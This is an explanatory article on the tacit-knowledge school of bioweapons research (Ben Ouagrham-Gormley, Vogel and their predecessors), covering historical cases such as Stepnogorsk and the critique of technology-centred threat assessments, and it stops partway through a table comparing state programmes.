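# Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Kathleen Vogel and the tacit-knowledge school of bioweapons research

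## What is tacit knowledge, and who brought it into bioweapons research?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University and Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University study why biological weapons have proved so hard to make. After obtaining a dangerous germ or toxin, somebody still has to turn it into a weapon that people can store, deliver and rely on, which specialists call weaponisation. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans such weapons but has no verification system, so governments have to estimate who might be able to build one. Many of those estimates start from the spread of pathogens, equipment and published research. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel argue that these estimates leave out the hardest part, which is practical know-how that nobody has fully written down, and the organisation a group needs to build up that know-how and pass it on. They took this idea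 from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how social conditions shape scientific work and technology.

### Knowing more than one can write down

Tacit knowledge is skill and know-how that is not, or cannot be, fully written down. People usually learn it by practice or by working beside someone who has it. Explicit knowledge is set down in words, formulas, protocols or data, which anyone can copy and send on.

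A dispute among physicists shows the difference. In the 1980s and 1990s, a group in Moscow reported measurements of the quality of sapphire, meaning how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away, with a precision that laboratories elsewhere thought impossible. Physicists were considering sapphire mirrors for a new generation of gravitational-wave detectors, but American and British laboratories could not reproduce the results, and mistrust grew. *A little knowledge*, a 2014 editorial in Nature, describes how the dispute was resolved. The Moscow physicists hung their sapphire cylinders from fine fibres, and they had mentioned in print that the fibres carried a "fatty film", but not where the grease came from. Their Western colleagues struggled with various lubricants for years before they realised that one member of the Russian group sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose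 or behind his ear. When they did the same, they got similar results, provided the grease came from the right person.

This could happen without anyone hiding anything. One extra sentence in a methods section would have given the source of the grease, but neither side knew it was worth writing.

Harry Collins, a British sociologist who studied the sapphire dispute through fieldwork among the physicists, writes that Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, was the first to suggest that scientists have tacit knowledge (Collins 2001). In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi argued that skilled people follow rules they cannot state. A cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall so that, for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the path varies inversely with the square of the speed. Knowing this formula does not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi also recalled watching a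 machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary that failed for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran well in Germany. He summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell", a line people still quote, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966).

Collins made Polanyi's philosophical point about knowing into something a sociologist could observe. In 1970, looking for a master's thesis topic, he wandered around the laboratories of the University of Essex and found a group trying to replicate a new type of laser, as he told an interviewer for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). He then traced how other laboratories had tried to build the same device and where each had got its information. He reported the results in *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), named after the laser. No laboratory had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had dealt directly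 with people who had a working one, usually over some time; talking to a go-between who had never built one did not help. Collins had not heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote the paper, and a referee pointed out that he was describing it.

A laser either works or it does not, so when competent physicists in that study failed to build one from good documents, their failure was evidence that the documents left something out. Researchers studying weapons programmes later looked for the same pattern in archives and interviews.

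In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins distinguished tacit knowledge that people could put into words, but have not, from tacit knowledge that cannot be put into words, either because it lies in the trained body or because it belongs to a community. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, explains that Collins locates this collective knowledge in society itself, and that individuals draw on it as parasites do on a host. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses a simpler division into two types. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* with her reply, quotes it at length. Some tacit knowledge, she writes, could conceivably become explicit, but people have to meet face to face to identify it and pass it on. Other tacit knowledge stays unspoken because it depends on deeply unconscious mechanisms or is too complex to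 put into words, and people can pass it on only by working together for a long time.

The distinction affects how long tacit knowledge can remain a barrier. One observant visitor wrote down the trick with the grease as an instruction that anyone can now read in *Nature*, but nobody has done the same for balancing on a bicycle. So anyone who shows that a technique once depended on tacit knowledge also has to ask which sort it was and whether anybody has since had a reason to write it down.

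Bioweapons scholars add the idea of communal knowledge, which is tacit knowledge that a team holds as a whole but no single member has. It is narrower than Collins's collective knowledge, which belongs to a whole society, and more fragile, since it tends to disappear when the team splits up.

### The argument that the bomb could be uninvented

In 1995, the Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the study of tacit knowledge from lasers to nuclear weapons in an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*. They challenged the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb. MacKenzie reprinted the article essentially unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

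That commonplace, they argued, rests on a picture of science as impersonal and cumulative. It would be true if weapon designers needed only explicit knowledge, because half a century of publication has put much of the relevant physics irrevocably in the public domain. But tacit skills decay when nobody practises them, and they die out if no new generation learns them from the old. If all design and production stopped for, say, two generations, the ability to act on the surviving documents might be lost. People who wanted the weapon back would have to reinvent it, with much of the trial and error that implies, rather than copy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to the work of archaeologists who have taught themselves to chip flint as Stone Age people did. The archaeologists learned slowly, and nobody can be fully sure whether they recovered the old skill or created a new one.

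MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their evidence from the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, and the history of how nuclear weapons spread to other states. For the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they retold the main points in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* They write that the physicists of the Manhattan Project had expected the design to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too simple, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it, with some of the best physicists in Europe and Stalin's full backing, and took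 four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also began by copying the American bomb, with several scientists who had worked on it, and took longer than the Manhattan Project.

The Soviet case is striking, but missing know-how can't explain all four years. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the country was in ruins and had to produce its own plutonium. The interviews have a weakness too, because weapons designers have an interest in believing that no document or computer could replace their judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi called their evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right.

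They also listed reasons not to push the argument too far. Knowing that a task is feasible makes people more willing to attempt it and helps them decide where to concentrate. Relevant skills exist outside weapons programmes, above all in the nuclear power industry. And past programmes may have been needlessly elaborate, so someone content with a crude device might get by with much less. They therefore still considered control over fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires, indispensable. In MacKenzie's book they settled on comparing the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and may steady an otherwise unstable situation, a much weaker claim than that it makes a weapon impossible.

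Nuclear weapons were an unpromising place to look for the influence of unwritten skill, because their physics is thoroughly documented and policy had long concentrated on scarce materials. If skill mattered even there, it was natural to ask whether it mattered for other weapons. When Collins listed existing studies of tacit knowledge in 2001, he included nuclear weapons and biological procedures as separate items. The question of skill is more important for biological weapons, because biology has no counterpart to scarce uranium and plutonium. If written instructions and bought equipment were enough to make a biological weapon, little else would prevent someone from making one.

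Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's wording shows her debt to MacKenzie and Spinardi, who had stressed the "local, situated, person-specific, private, and noncumulative" side of scientific knowledge. In a passage that Eden and colleagues quote, her book describes tacit knowledge as "local, person specific, private, and noncumulative". The reservations about the nuclear argument also apply to bioweapons. Biology has a large civilian industry in which people acquire laboratory skills, and some attackers might settle for something crude. One advantage of the nuclear case is that a test explosion shows everyone whether a bomb programme has succeeded. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concedes in her reply to the reviewers that bioweapons work has no such clear milestones.

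### A chemist and an economist

Vogel began as a laboratory scientist. Her curriculum vitae lists a doctorate in chemistry from Princeton in 1998 and several early papers on how carbon monoxide and other small molecules bind to proteins that contain haem, the iron compound in blood. She left that field almost at once for postdoctoral posts in weapons nonproliferation and peace studies. In 2003 she held a fellowship at the US State Department, where she worked on policy engagement with former Soviet bioweapons facilities and the scientists who had worked in them. She joined the STS department at Cornell in January 2004.

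American officials in those years worried about a "brain drain", in which impoverished Soviet weapons scientists would take their expertise to hostile states or terrorists. Vogel's article "Bioweapons Proliferation: Where Science Studies and Public Policy Collide", published in *Social Studies of Science* in October 2006, describes a collision between two views of expertise. People in policy debates tended to treat weapons knowledge as a commodity that a scientist could carry across a border or a terrorist could look up. Scholars in science studies saw it as local, slow to accumulate and hard to move, and Vogel argued that policy should start from the second view. She makes the same argument briefly in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, an undated abstract on a former Soviet production facility in Kazakhstan. She writes that a militarily useful biological weapon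 is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure", because it also takes skills that the people who once did the work built up through experience.

This reasoning makes a terrorist with a recipe look less dangerous and an experienced Soviet team look more dangerous, so it mattered for how the United States spent its nonproliferation money. But Vogel was writing about militarily useful and mass-casualty weapons, and one can infer little about smaller, cruder attacks from a single production facility.

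Ben Ouagrham-Gormley trained as a development economist in Paris. Her doctorate was on the conversion of the Russian defence industry to civilian work, and for a related study she interviewed defence enterprise directors and local authorities in twenty Russian cities, according to the profile and curriculum vitae in George Mason University's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley*. From 1999 to 2001 she lived in Kazakhstan as director of research at the Almaty office of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a Californian institute, and she drew on her fieldwork there on the former Soviet bioweapons programmes for *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She has taught at George Mason since 2008. Her questions about management, budgets and how work is organised reflect her background. Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and elsewhere, has focused more on how analysts came to see the threat in purely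 technical terms.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel first overlapped in 1998 and 1999, as postdoctoral fellows at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey. In 2003 they published a paper together on the future of Stepnogorsk, a former Soviet bioweapons plant in Kazakhstan. From 2008 to 2012 the Carnegie Corporation funded an oral history in which about fifty American and Soviet scientists, technicians and administrators described their work in the two countries' programmes. The project led to a short documentary, *The Anthrax Diaries*, and plans for a book of the same name.

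Their best-known joint article, "The Social Context Shaping Bioweapons (Non)Proliferation", appeared in March 2010. Their work together then moved gradually from Soviet history to new biology. The publication list in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Kathleen M. Vogel* includes a 2016 piece on gene drives, which are engineered genes that spread through a wild population, a 2018 case study of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and a 2020 article on who funded He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the genomes of human embryos that were later born as babies. In 2022 the pair published two articles questioning American fears about China, one on its recruitment of scientists from abroad and the other on its hacking of biomedical data. Vogel also lists an accepted and forthcoming joint paper on how scientists in China and Russia have spoken up about the editing of heritable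 human genes.

### In what sense a school

"School" is a convenient label for these scholars, who have no institute, membership or manifesto. Neither the four reviewers in the roundtable nor Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in her reply uses the word for them. Vogel, writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013, called herself only "a proponent" of one of two competing models of how biotechnology develops.

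The school has identifiable members. In the roundtable by Lynn Eden and colleagues, Eden calls Vogel Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's "closest collaborator". Philip Egert groups Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book with the work of Vogel and of James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, two British researchers who have written on tacit knowledge and the BWC. Alex Spelling adds Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris, who with Jefferson have criticised what they call myths about synthetic biology. Vogel helped to arrange a workshop on intelligence and biotechnology in London in September 2012 at which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley spoke, and both women wrote chapters for a volume on biological threats that Lentzos edited. Michael Dennis connects the group to nuclear history. His *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, which appeared in the same issue as Vogel's 2013 article, examines the nuclear case, and he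 later wrote with Vogel about bringing STS to intelligence analysts.

These scholars share a method, sociotechnical assessment, which Vogel sets out in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*. Analysts using it study people, skills, organisations and local conditions together with materials and equipment. The scholars all criticise assessments that infer danger directly from the spread of technology. They do not agree on everything, and Revill and Jefferson in particular give more weight to the ways tacit knowledge can spread or become explicit.

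Governments have taken some notice of this work. In the summer of 2015, the American delegation submitted a paper on tacit knowledge to a BWC meeting. The delegation cited both Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and urged the treaty's members to agree on what the term means before they judge the next new technology.

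## What do they think technology-centred threat assessments get wrong?

In 2009, the US government published the sort of assessment that Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticise, six years before its delegation urged other countries to think about tacit knowledge. In the National Security Council's *National Strategy for Countering Biological Threats*, the Obama administration predicted that the technologies behind modern biology would keep spreading and that people with bad intentions would find them easier to exploit "as the barriers of technical expertise and monetary costs decline". It estimated that an effective release of a lethal agent over an unprotected population could endanger hundreds of thousands of people and cost more than a trillion dollars. The administration had a sensible reason for acting early, because biological weapons work is hard to tell from legitimate work and the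 government might therefore never get a specific warning.

The council cited a few past cases to support its prediction that expertise would matter less. The Rajneeshee cult contaminated American salad bars with salmonella in the 1980s, making hundreds of people ill but killing nobody. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a roof in the 1990s, but used a strain that did not cause disease. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five, and in the same year coalition forces in Afghanistan found evidence that al-Qaeda wanted biological weapons. These cases show that some groups want such weapons and that one attacker managed to kill with anthrax, but not that expertise matters less than it used to.

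Others put the same view more strongly. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) reported that Thomas Inglesby, a physician who works on biosecurity, had argued that a terrorist organisation, a small group or "even an individual" could now plausibly develop biological weapons. In April 2013 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that access to the most dangerous technologies was no longer limited to a few states. He wrote that biological materials and technologies "move easily in our globalized economy", as do the people with the expertise to use them. Vogel quotes this passage at the head of her article in *Studies in Intelligence*. Clapper's office kept the passage in a later assessment, *Biological Warfare*, and added a warning about genome editing.

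Gerald Epstein, then a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, set out the reasoning behind these assessments at Vogel's London workshop in 2012. In Vogel's summary, he argued that information, materials, equipment and trained people are spreading through companies and universities in many countries. On this view, as biotechnology becomes more powerful, familiar and decentralised, states and terrorists will use it to overcome technical barriers and get around existing controls, so the threat should grow quickly. Vogel rejects this view and says it assumes a "fixed linear or exponential" course of development, though Epstein might not have put it that way.

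### Is this technological determinism?

Critics call this way of thinking technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops along its own path and alone determines what people can do. In the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, Philip Egert applies the label to the models a federal advisory board used to judge risky influenza research. He also applies it to a remark by Daniel Gerstein, a former Homeland Security official, that the world is "literally one rogue microbiologist away" from a potentially devastating attack. The New Books Network's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, an introduction to an interview with Vogel about her 2013 book, names technological determinism as one feature of the outlook she criticises.

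The officials would probably reject the determinist label. In his written statement (Senate Armed Services Committee 2013), Clapper called for collaboration among experts "from the political and social sciences to natural sciences". The National Security Council wrote that the risk was evolving "in unpredictable ways" and assumed that it would depend partly on whether people believed biological weapons were legitimate and effective. A strict determinist would not have written either passage. The label fits Gerstein's remark better than it fits the strategy. A fairer complaint about the strategy and Clapper's statement is that they mention expertise without discussing which skills a weapon requires, how long people need to learn them, or whether a particular group could use them.

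Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces the errors in these assessments to three mistaken beliefs. The first is that biological weapons must be cheap and easy to make because they need no scarce material like enriched uranium. She replies that living organisms are less predictable than uranium because they evolve and react to handling. The second is that a scientific paper or protocol records the work so completely that even an untrained reader could repeat it. The third is that new equipment is a black box that anyone can operate, so each advance leads to deskilling, meaning that less skilled people can do what once took experts.

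She and Inglesby both argue that the nuclear model does not suit biological weapons. He wanted a new approach because he believed the barriers had fallen, whereas she wants one because she thinks governments have been focusing on the wrong barrier.

She also thinks the mistake does harm, and Egert repeats two of her examples. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his organisation had considered biological weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how simple they were to make. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, suspected that American talk of easy bioweapons was a trick to make terrorists waste their time. If Zawahiri was telling the truth, public warnings helped create al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons, although his remark isn't evidence of whether the warnings were accurate.

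### Revolution or evolution

Vogel describes the dispute as one between two models of how biotechnology develops. She calls them "biotech revolution", which is Epstein's, and "biotech evolution", which came from Paul Martin, a University of Sheffield sociologist who spoke on the same panel. Her labels are not neutral, since she describes the revolution story as "a dystopian tale" in *Intelligent assessment* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2013).

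Martin drew on research by social scientists who had followed particular biotechnologies, some for 20 to 30 years. Few of the innovations succeeded. Those that did came out of incremental work by many collaborators and typically took 35 years to mature and become useful. On this view, economic, social and scientific conditions can slow a technology or send it in an unexpected direction, and they affect its misuse as much as its proper use.

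Someone who accepts the first model will collect different evidence from someone who accepts the second. Vogel lists the factors in each model, which pair up roughly as follows.

| Subject | Evidence in the revolution model | Evidence in the evolution model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Journal articles, textbooks, websites and genome databases | Know-how that people learn at the laboratory bench |
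| Materials and equipment | Whether people can obtain pathogens, supplies, machines and money | Whether the equipment will work in a given place, such as an outpost in Afghanistan |
| Products | The finished products of biotechnology | The labour and problem-solving behind a stable product |
| Industry | The economic forces driving biotechnology | The struggles of well-funded companies to make use of new discoveries |
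| Spread | The global diffusion of biotechnology | How particular people affect a technology's design, use and transfer |

The 35-year figure comes from commercial biotechnology, as Vogel acknowledges, and she says only that the same patterns may hold across the life sciences. A company developing a drug has to prove that it is safe and effective and then sell it at a profit, and an attacker has to do none of this. The figure also measures how long a new technique takes to mature, not how long a newcomer needs to learn a mature one. Biologists first combined DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, so by Martin's reckoning that technique was reaching maturity at about the time of the workshop. His research is a good reason to doubt that a new discovery will quickly become a weapon, but a much weaker reason to be calm about techniques that laboratories have used for decades.

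Vogel answers the common forecast that biology will spread as computing did by citing James Cortada, a historian of information technology. Cortada found that computing itself spread much as other technologies had. It needed government support, as well as programmers, vendors and corporate customers in each country. He thought people had drawn conclusions about its spread too early, without enough research into these conditions.

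Analysts may concentrate on the spread of technology because that is what they have information on, whatever they believe about determinism. In *Improving Intelligence on Emerging Bioweapons Threats*, an opinion piece about the workshop, Vogel reports that intelligence practitioners there told her they typically have little evidence of anyone developing biological weapons, and far more information about biotechnology in general than they can sort through. They said they also have to produce a constant stream of short reports on current events, which leaves little time for long studies.

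### The frame and the poliovirus

Vogel's fullest account of how these habits took hold is *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She uses the idea of a technological frame, a set of shared assumptions that leads a group to treat some facts about a technology as important and overlook others. She argues that American analysts worked within a biotech revolution frame and so focused on materials and end products, on the future more than the past, and on the geographical spread of new tools. She proposes replacing it with a "biosocial frame", in which analysts would also study the social setting of the work. Vogel applies the idea to the CIA as well as to weapons makers, since analysts also work in organisations with their own routines, secrets and ideas about who counts as an expert.

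One of her cases began in 2002, when virologists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus without using any natural virus. They had bought their materials and equipment commercially and described the experiment in *Science*. Members of Congress drafted a resolution expressing serious concern that the journal had published instructions for making polio, and the experiment became a standard example of how easily a terrorist might do the same.

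Vogel looked at how the virologists had done the work and found that they obtained the commercial materials without much trouble. They got stuck on one preparation they had to make themselves, and the experiment succeeded only after they learned to judge, from visual and other sensory cues, when it was ready. The paper did not describe this skill. Others who tried to repeat the experiment without it failed, even with free access to the materials and written protocols, and Vogel reports that even the few virologists who specialise in polio found the skill hard to acquire.

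Like the failed lasers in Collins's study, the failed attempts are the best part of this evidence. They refute the claim that anyone who read the article could make the virus. But one team had acquired the skill through practice, so others could acquire it too. The case also concerns one method as it stood at the time, and another method might not need the same skill. The Stony Brook virologists had not made a weapon, so the case leaves out the later stages of weaponisation, where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks most of the difficulty lies.

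Vogel's article in *Studies in Intelligence* adds a larger experiment, the J. Craig Venter Institute's synthesis of the whole genome of a small bacterium, published in January 2008. Ten researchers worked on it for several years with help from three gene-synthesis companies, assembling the genome piece by piece and checking it at many stages. Vogel concluded that synthesis was becoming more demanding as genomes grew larger. That was a fair description of the most advanced work in 2013, but the first people to do something usually find it harder than those who do it later.

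### Whose expertise counted in Iraq

The book's other main case is about the analysts. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials said that Saddam Hussein's government had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and Secretary of State Colin Powell described them to the United Nations Security Council. Investigators found none after the invasion. The claim came mainly from Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi refugee in Germany with the code name Curveball, who presented himself as a chemical engineer with inside knowledge.

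Patel (2013), in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, a write-up of a talk Vogel gave at Georgia Tech, summarises her explanation. The CIA's technical weapons specialists worked separately from its non-technical analysts. The specialists found the technical detail in Alwan's account so convincing that they did not look for further confirmation, while colleagues who might have doubted the man himself had too little say. Journalists later found that Alwan had studied chemical engineering and had also driven a taxi, so Patel oversimplifies in writing that those colleagues could have told the specialists he was really a taxi driver. Alwan's engineering training helps to explain why his story sounded right to engineers.

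In the book, Vogel adds two other influences, secrecy and the style of intelligence writing. One chapter, "CNN with secrets", is about the CIA's short daily reports for policymakers.

Others have explained the failure differently. At the talk, Jenna Jordan, a scholar in the audience, suggested that the political setting must have strongly influenced how analysts read their information. Vogel agreed that politics had an influence but said analysts were also repackaging old data instead of collecting new data. At the 2013 hearing, Clapper recalled that critics of the prewar intelligence estimate had blamed group-think, unvetted sources and the suppression of dissent. Their explanation is close to Vogel's but doesn't depend on the idea of tacit knowledge. A thorough check on Alwan's background would have exposed him even if mobile laboratories were easy to build. The Iraqi case therefore supports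 Vogel's claim that agencies gave technical experts too much authority, but offers little support for her separate claim that weapons makers depend on unwritten skill.

### More scientists, or different experts?

American intelligence agencies had concentrated technical specialists since the early 1990s, when the CIA set up a Nonproliferation Center. The Defense Intelligence Agency added a scientific advisory group in 1998, and in 2001 the CIA replaced its centre with the larger one that later handled the Iraqi claims. Vogel argues that after Iraq the agencies again turned to technical specialists. A presidential commission on the intelligence failures reported in 2005, and the following year the government created the Biological Sciences Experts Group, a pool of outside life scientists and weapons specialists whom analysts could consult. The group hired them through a programme originally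 meant to bring social scientists and other outside scholars to the CIA. Vogel found no sign that it had hired any historians or social scientists, though she relied on public information and an email from an unnamed official.

Vogel argues that more biologists wouldn't solve the problem, and her reason comes from David Gooding, who studied how scientists learn to experiment. He found that once people have mastered a procedure, the skills behind it "drop out of the account" they give of their work. A biologist may therefore honestly tell an analyst that a technique is simple, having forgotten how long it took to learn. It often takes an outsider's questions to reveal the skill.

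A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center partly supports this diagnosis. According to the brief, analysts of biological threats have "virtually no contact" with social scientists who could explain how scientific work depends on its setting. But the analysts' links with science advisers are also limited and ad hoc, which suggests that they are short of technical advice too.

Vogel's remedy is a permanent team in which social scientists and technical specialists share responsibility for each assessment. She also suggests a "red team" of outsiders to challenge the prevailing technical view. For a given technology, members would find out how long people take to learn the necessary skills, what training and management they need, how the skills spread or fail to spread, and whether anyone has since written them down. They would also study failures, which analysts tend to neglect. Vogel wants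 analysts to apply this sociotechnical assessment to specific people in specific places instead of to biotechnology in general.

Vogel gives no example of a sociotechnical team outperforming a purely technical one. Margaret Kosal, another member of the Georgia Tech audience, saw a tension in Vogel's wish to give policymakers more technical detail while also giving non-technical analysts a larger role. A bigger obstacle may be that a sociotechnical team would need more evidence about actual weapons efforts than a technical one does, and that evidence is already scarce. Historians can interview retired weapons scientists for years, but an analyst studying a secret laboratory may not know who works there or how well they work together.

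### What governments took up

The working paper that the American delegation submitted to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) meeting in August 2015 took up part of the argument. According to extracts in the BWC's *Report of the Meeting of Experts* (2015), the delegation called tacit knowledge a "risk modulator", meaning that it can raise or lower the risk. A group with materials and methods but no people with the right experience will struggle to make a weapon. If experienced people spread their skills, however, the risk may rise even when no materials change hands. The delegation added that automation might eventually make some tacit knowledge obsolete, while people learning the newer technologies would develop new kinds.

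This was more cautious than either the 2009 strategy or its critics. The delegation no longer assumed that barriers of expertise were steadily falling, but it also did not treat tacit knowledge as a permanent defence. In the extracts, it wrote mainly about individual scientists and their experience, and much less about teams and management, which are central to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account.

Cuba objected that the new emphasis on tacit knowledge would limit openness in scientific publishing and make it more expensive for developing countries to reproduce existing research. Its delegates feared that rich countries would use tacit knowledge as another reason to restrict scientific exchange, though they did not deny that such knowledge exists. Denmark had already told the same meeting that in 2014 it had begun to regulate sensitive know-how and skills as well as materials.

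Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was pleased with the American paper, but she worried about who would review new technology. Switzerland had proposed a committee of technical experts, and she wanted it to include scholars who study science and people who use the technology in question. She cited the dispute over publishing experiments on H5N1 bird flu. The American advisory board had missed important details in its first review, and these emerged later at a World Health Organization meeting of scientists who worked with influenza viruses. The board then dropped its opposition to publication.

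Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist who reviewed Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book for the roundtable, thinks its picture of American policy is out of date. He writes that policy used to concentrate on "the stuff", but that in more recent documents "expertise has achieved equal footing", both in concern about where weapons experts go and in efforts to keep the government's own expertise. He cites the Pentagon's 2014 strategy for countering weapons of mass destruction. He had worked on a new version of that strategy during a fellowship at the Pentagon, which made him well placed to judge but also gave him a stake in it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered several of his other criticisms but not this one.

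Clapper's reference to travelling experts and the Danish rules both support Montgomery and make it hard to argue that governments count only materials. But officials who worry about where experts go may still treat knowledge as something one scientist can carry across a border, as Vogel complained in 2006, and overlook knowledge that only a whole team holds.

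## What do past weapons programmes show about bioweapons knowledge?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel published "The Social Context Shaping Bioweapons (Non)Proliferation" in 2010, midway through their oral history of the American and Soviet programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) also draws on archives and interviews with former weapons scientists.

Some of these scientists first told her that the work was easy. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she recalls asking a Russian veteran, soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said of course they could, so she asked him to go through the job from beginning to end. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know or another specialist they would need. By the end he doubted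 his first answer, and American veterans responded the same way.

This fits David Gooding's finding that experienced people forget the skills behind their own procedures. A sceptic could reply that anyone who has to list a job's requirements will produce a long list. But these veterans did not call the work hard at first, so they were not simply guarding their professional pride, as MacKenzie and Spinardi's bomb designers may have been.

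She also learned that professionals had needed years to retrain. When the Soviet government set up Vector, a virus research centre near Novosibirsk, in the 1970s, it recruited accomplished virologists from the local university. They spent about five years learning weapons work, even though bioweapons scientists from another institute trained them. American veterans told her that it took about two decades before they felt they knew their agents well enough to use them as weapons. These recollections are imprecise, and they concern people working to a military standard. Other researchers cannot easily check them, because the grant ran out before she and Vogel could put all the interviews online.

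### Where a programme keeps its knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote in her 2012 *International Security* article, also called "Barriers to Bioweapons", that no political scientist had yet systematically identified how people acquire and use specialised bioweapons knowledge. Her own explanation begins with where that knowledge is held. She borrows the term "knowledge reservoirs" from research on business organisations, especially Linda Argote's.

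Documents are the main store of explicit knowledge, but scientists often change a protocol as they work and rarely record the change. Individuals have skills, including some they do not know they have, and teams hold communal knowledge. An organisation holds further knowledge in its habits and its division of labour, which determines who passes what to whom. A group that obtains only one of these stores may be unable to use it.

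Weapons programmes can also lose knowledge they have built up. In the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, Alex Spelling repeats an example from the book about American nuclear weapons. In the early 2000s the government wanted to resume making a foam material for Trident missile warheads, but specialists had retired since the Cold War, and the work ran into problems and rising costs.

The distinction between personal and communal knowledge led Ben Ouagrham-Gormley to reconsider the US policy of paying former Soviet weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes. The policy was meant to prevent a brain drain after the Soviet collapse, and she thought it sensible in the early 2000s. She told Hear This Idea that she and Vogel later found that it suited some institutes and not others. Where the important knowledge was communal, paying a team to stay together and study the same germs helped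 preserve the expertise that the United States wanted to fade. Breaking up such a team would do more for nonproliferation than monitoring it, though it might also send a few skilled individuals looking for work.

The rest of her framework concerns what makes knowledge grow or stagnate. The internal factors are how managers organise the work, how they treat people, and whether specialists from different fields trust and understand one another. The external factors are foreign help, political priority, the economy and location.

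These factors affect one another. Foreign help, for example, is useful only to people who know enough to use it. She told Hear This Idea that Libya bought uranium enrichment technology on the black market, and that much of it was later found still in its delivery crates because nobody could use it. Political priority also has to be maintained. She thinks a large programme needs what the historian Thomas Hughes called a heterogeneous engineer, somebody who keeps politicians, funders and scientists working towards the same end. General Leslie Groves did this for the Manhattan Project. The American bioweapons programme had nobody like him, and she blames this for its projects repeatedly stopping and starting.

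### Five years at Stepnogorsk

Her best example is anthrax production at Stepnogorsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The plant belonged to Biopreparat, which was nominally under a civilian industrial agency. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, a paper from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, records that the Ministry of Defence funded Biopreparat and that a lieutenant general headed it.

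Scientists at an institute in Russia had designed the weapon. They sent Stepnogorsk a sample of the agent and about 400 pages of documentation, but the staff there tried for two years and failed to produce it. The institute then sent a team to work beside them, which filled the gaps in their knowledge. It still took another three years of experiments and tests before the plant could produce the weapon, because both teams had to adapt the process to different equipment, local conditions and the skills available on site. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the final weapon differed from the one designed in Russia. She says that another facility also couldn't produce a Soviet smallpox weapon until its designers were on site.

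Stepnogorsk is a stronger test than most because the usual explanations for failure do not apply. Its staff were professionals who had both the agent and its documentation, and the designers worked in the same state programme and had every reason to help. If 400 pages of documentation were not enough for these staff, a terrorist with a journal article would probably do worse.

The five years are harder to interpret. Only the first two, which ended when the designers arrived, are direct evidence of missing know-how. The staff spent the other three adapting the work with the designers' help, which shows that even people with the tacit knowledge cannot start work at a new site right away. The time needed also depended on the Soviet government's demand for reliable production on an industrial scale. Someone who needed far less, or who never moved the work to a new site, would not face the same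 delay. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also describes the Soviet system as secretive, short of supplies and badly managed, which must have delayed the plant somewhat whatever its staff knew.

### Five programmes compared

The book sets the Soviet programme beside four others. Its figures and main findings are roughly as follows.

| Programme | Length and cost | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, an estimated $35 billion | Vast, fragmented and increasingly secret, with constant political interference | Several weapons based on natural agents, but none on genetically engineered ones |
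| United States | 27 years, about $700 million | Leading university scientists, but low priority and about a dozen agencies making decisions | A small arsenal that did not satisfy the military |
| Iraq | 20 years, with over $80 million spent in the last five | Loyal party members replaced competent scientists, who worked under threat of violence | No effective weapon |
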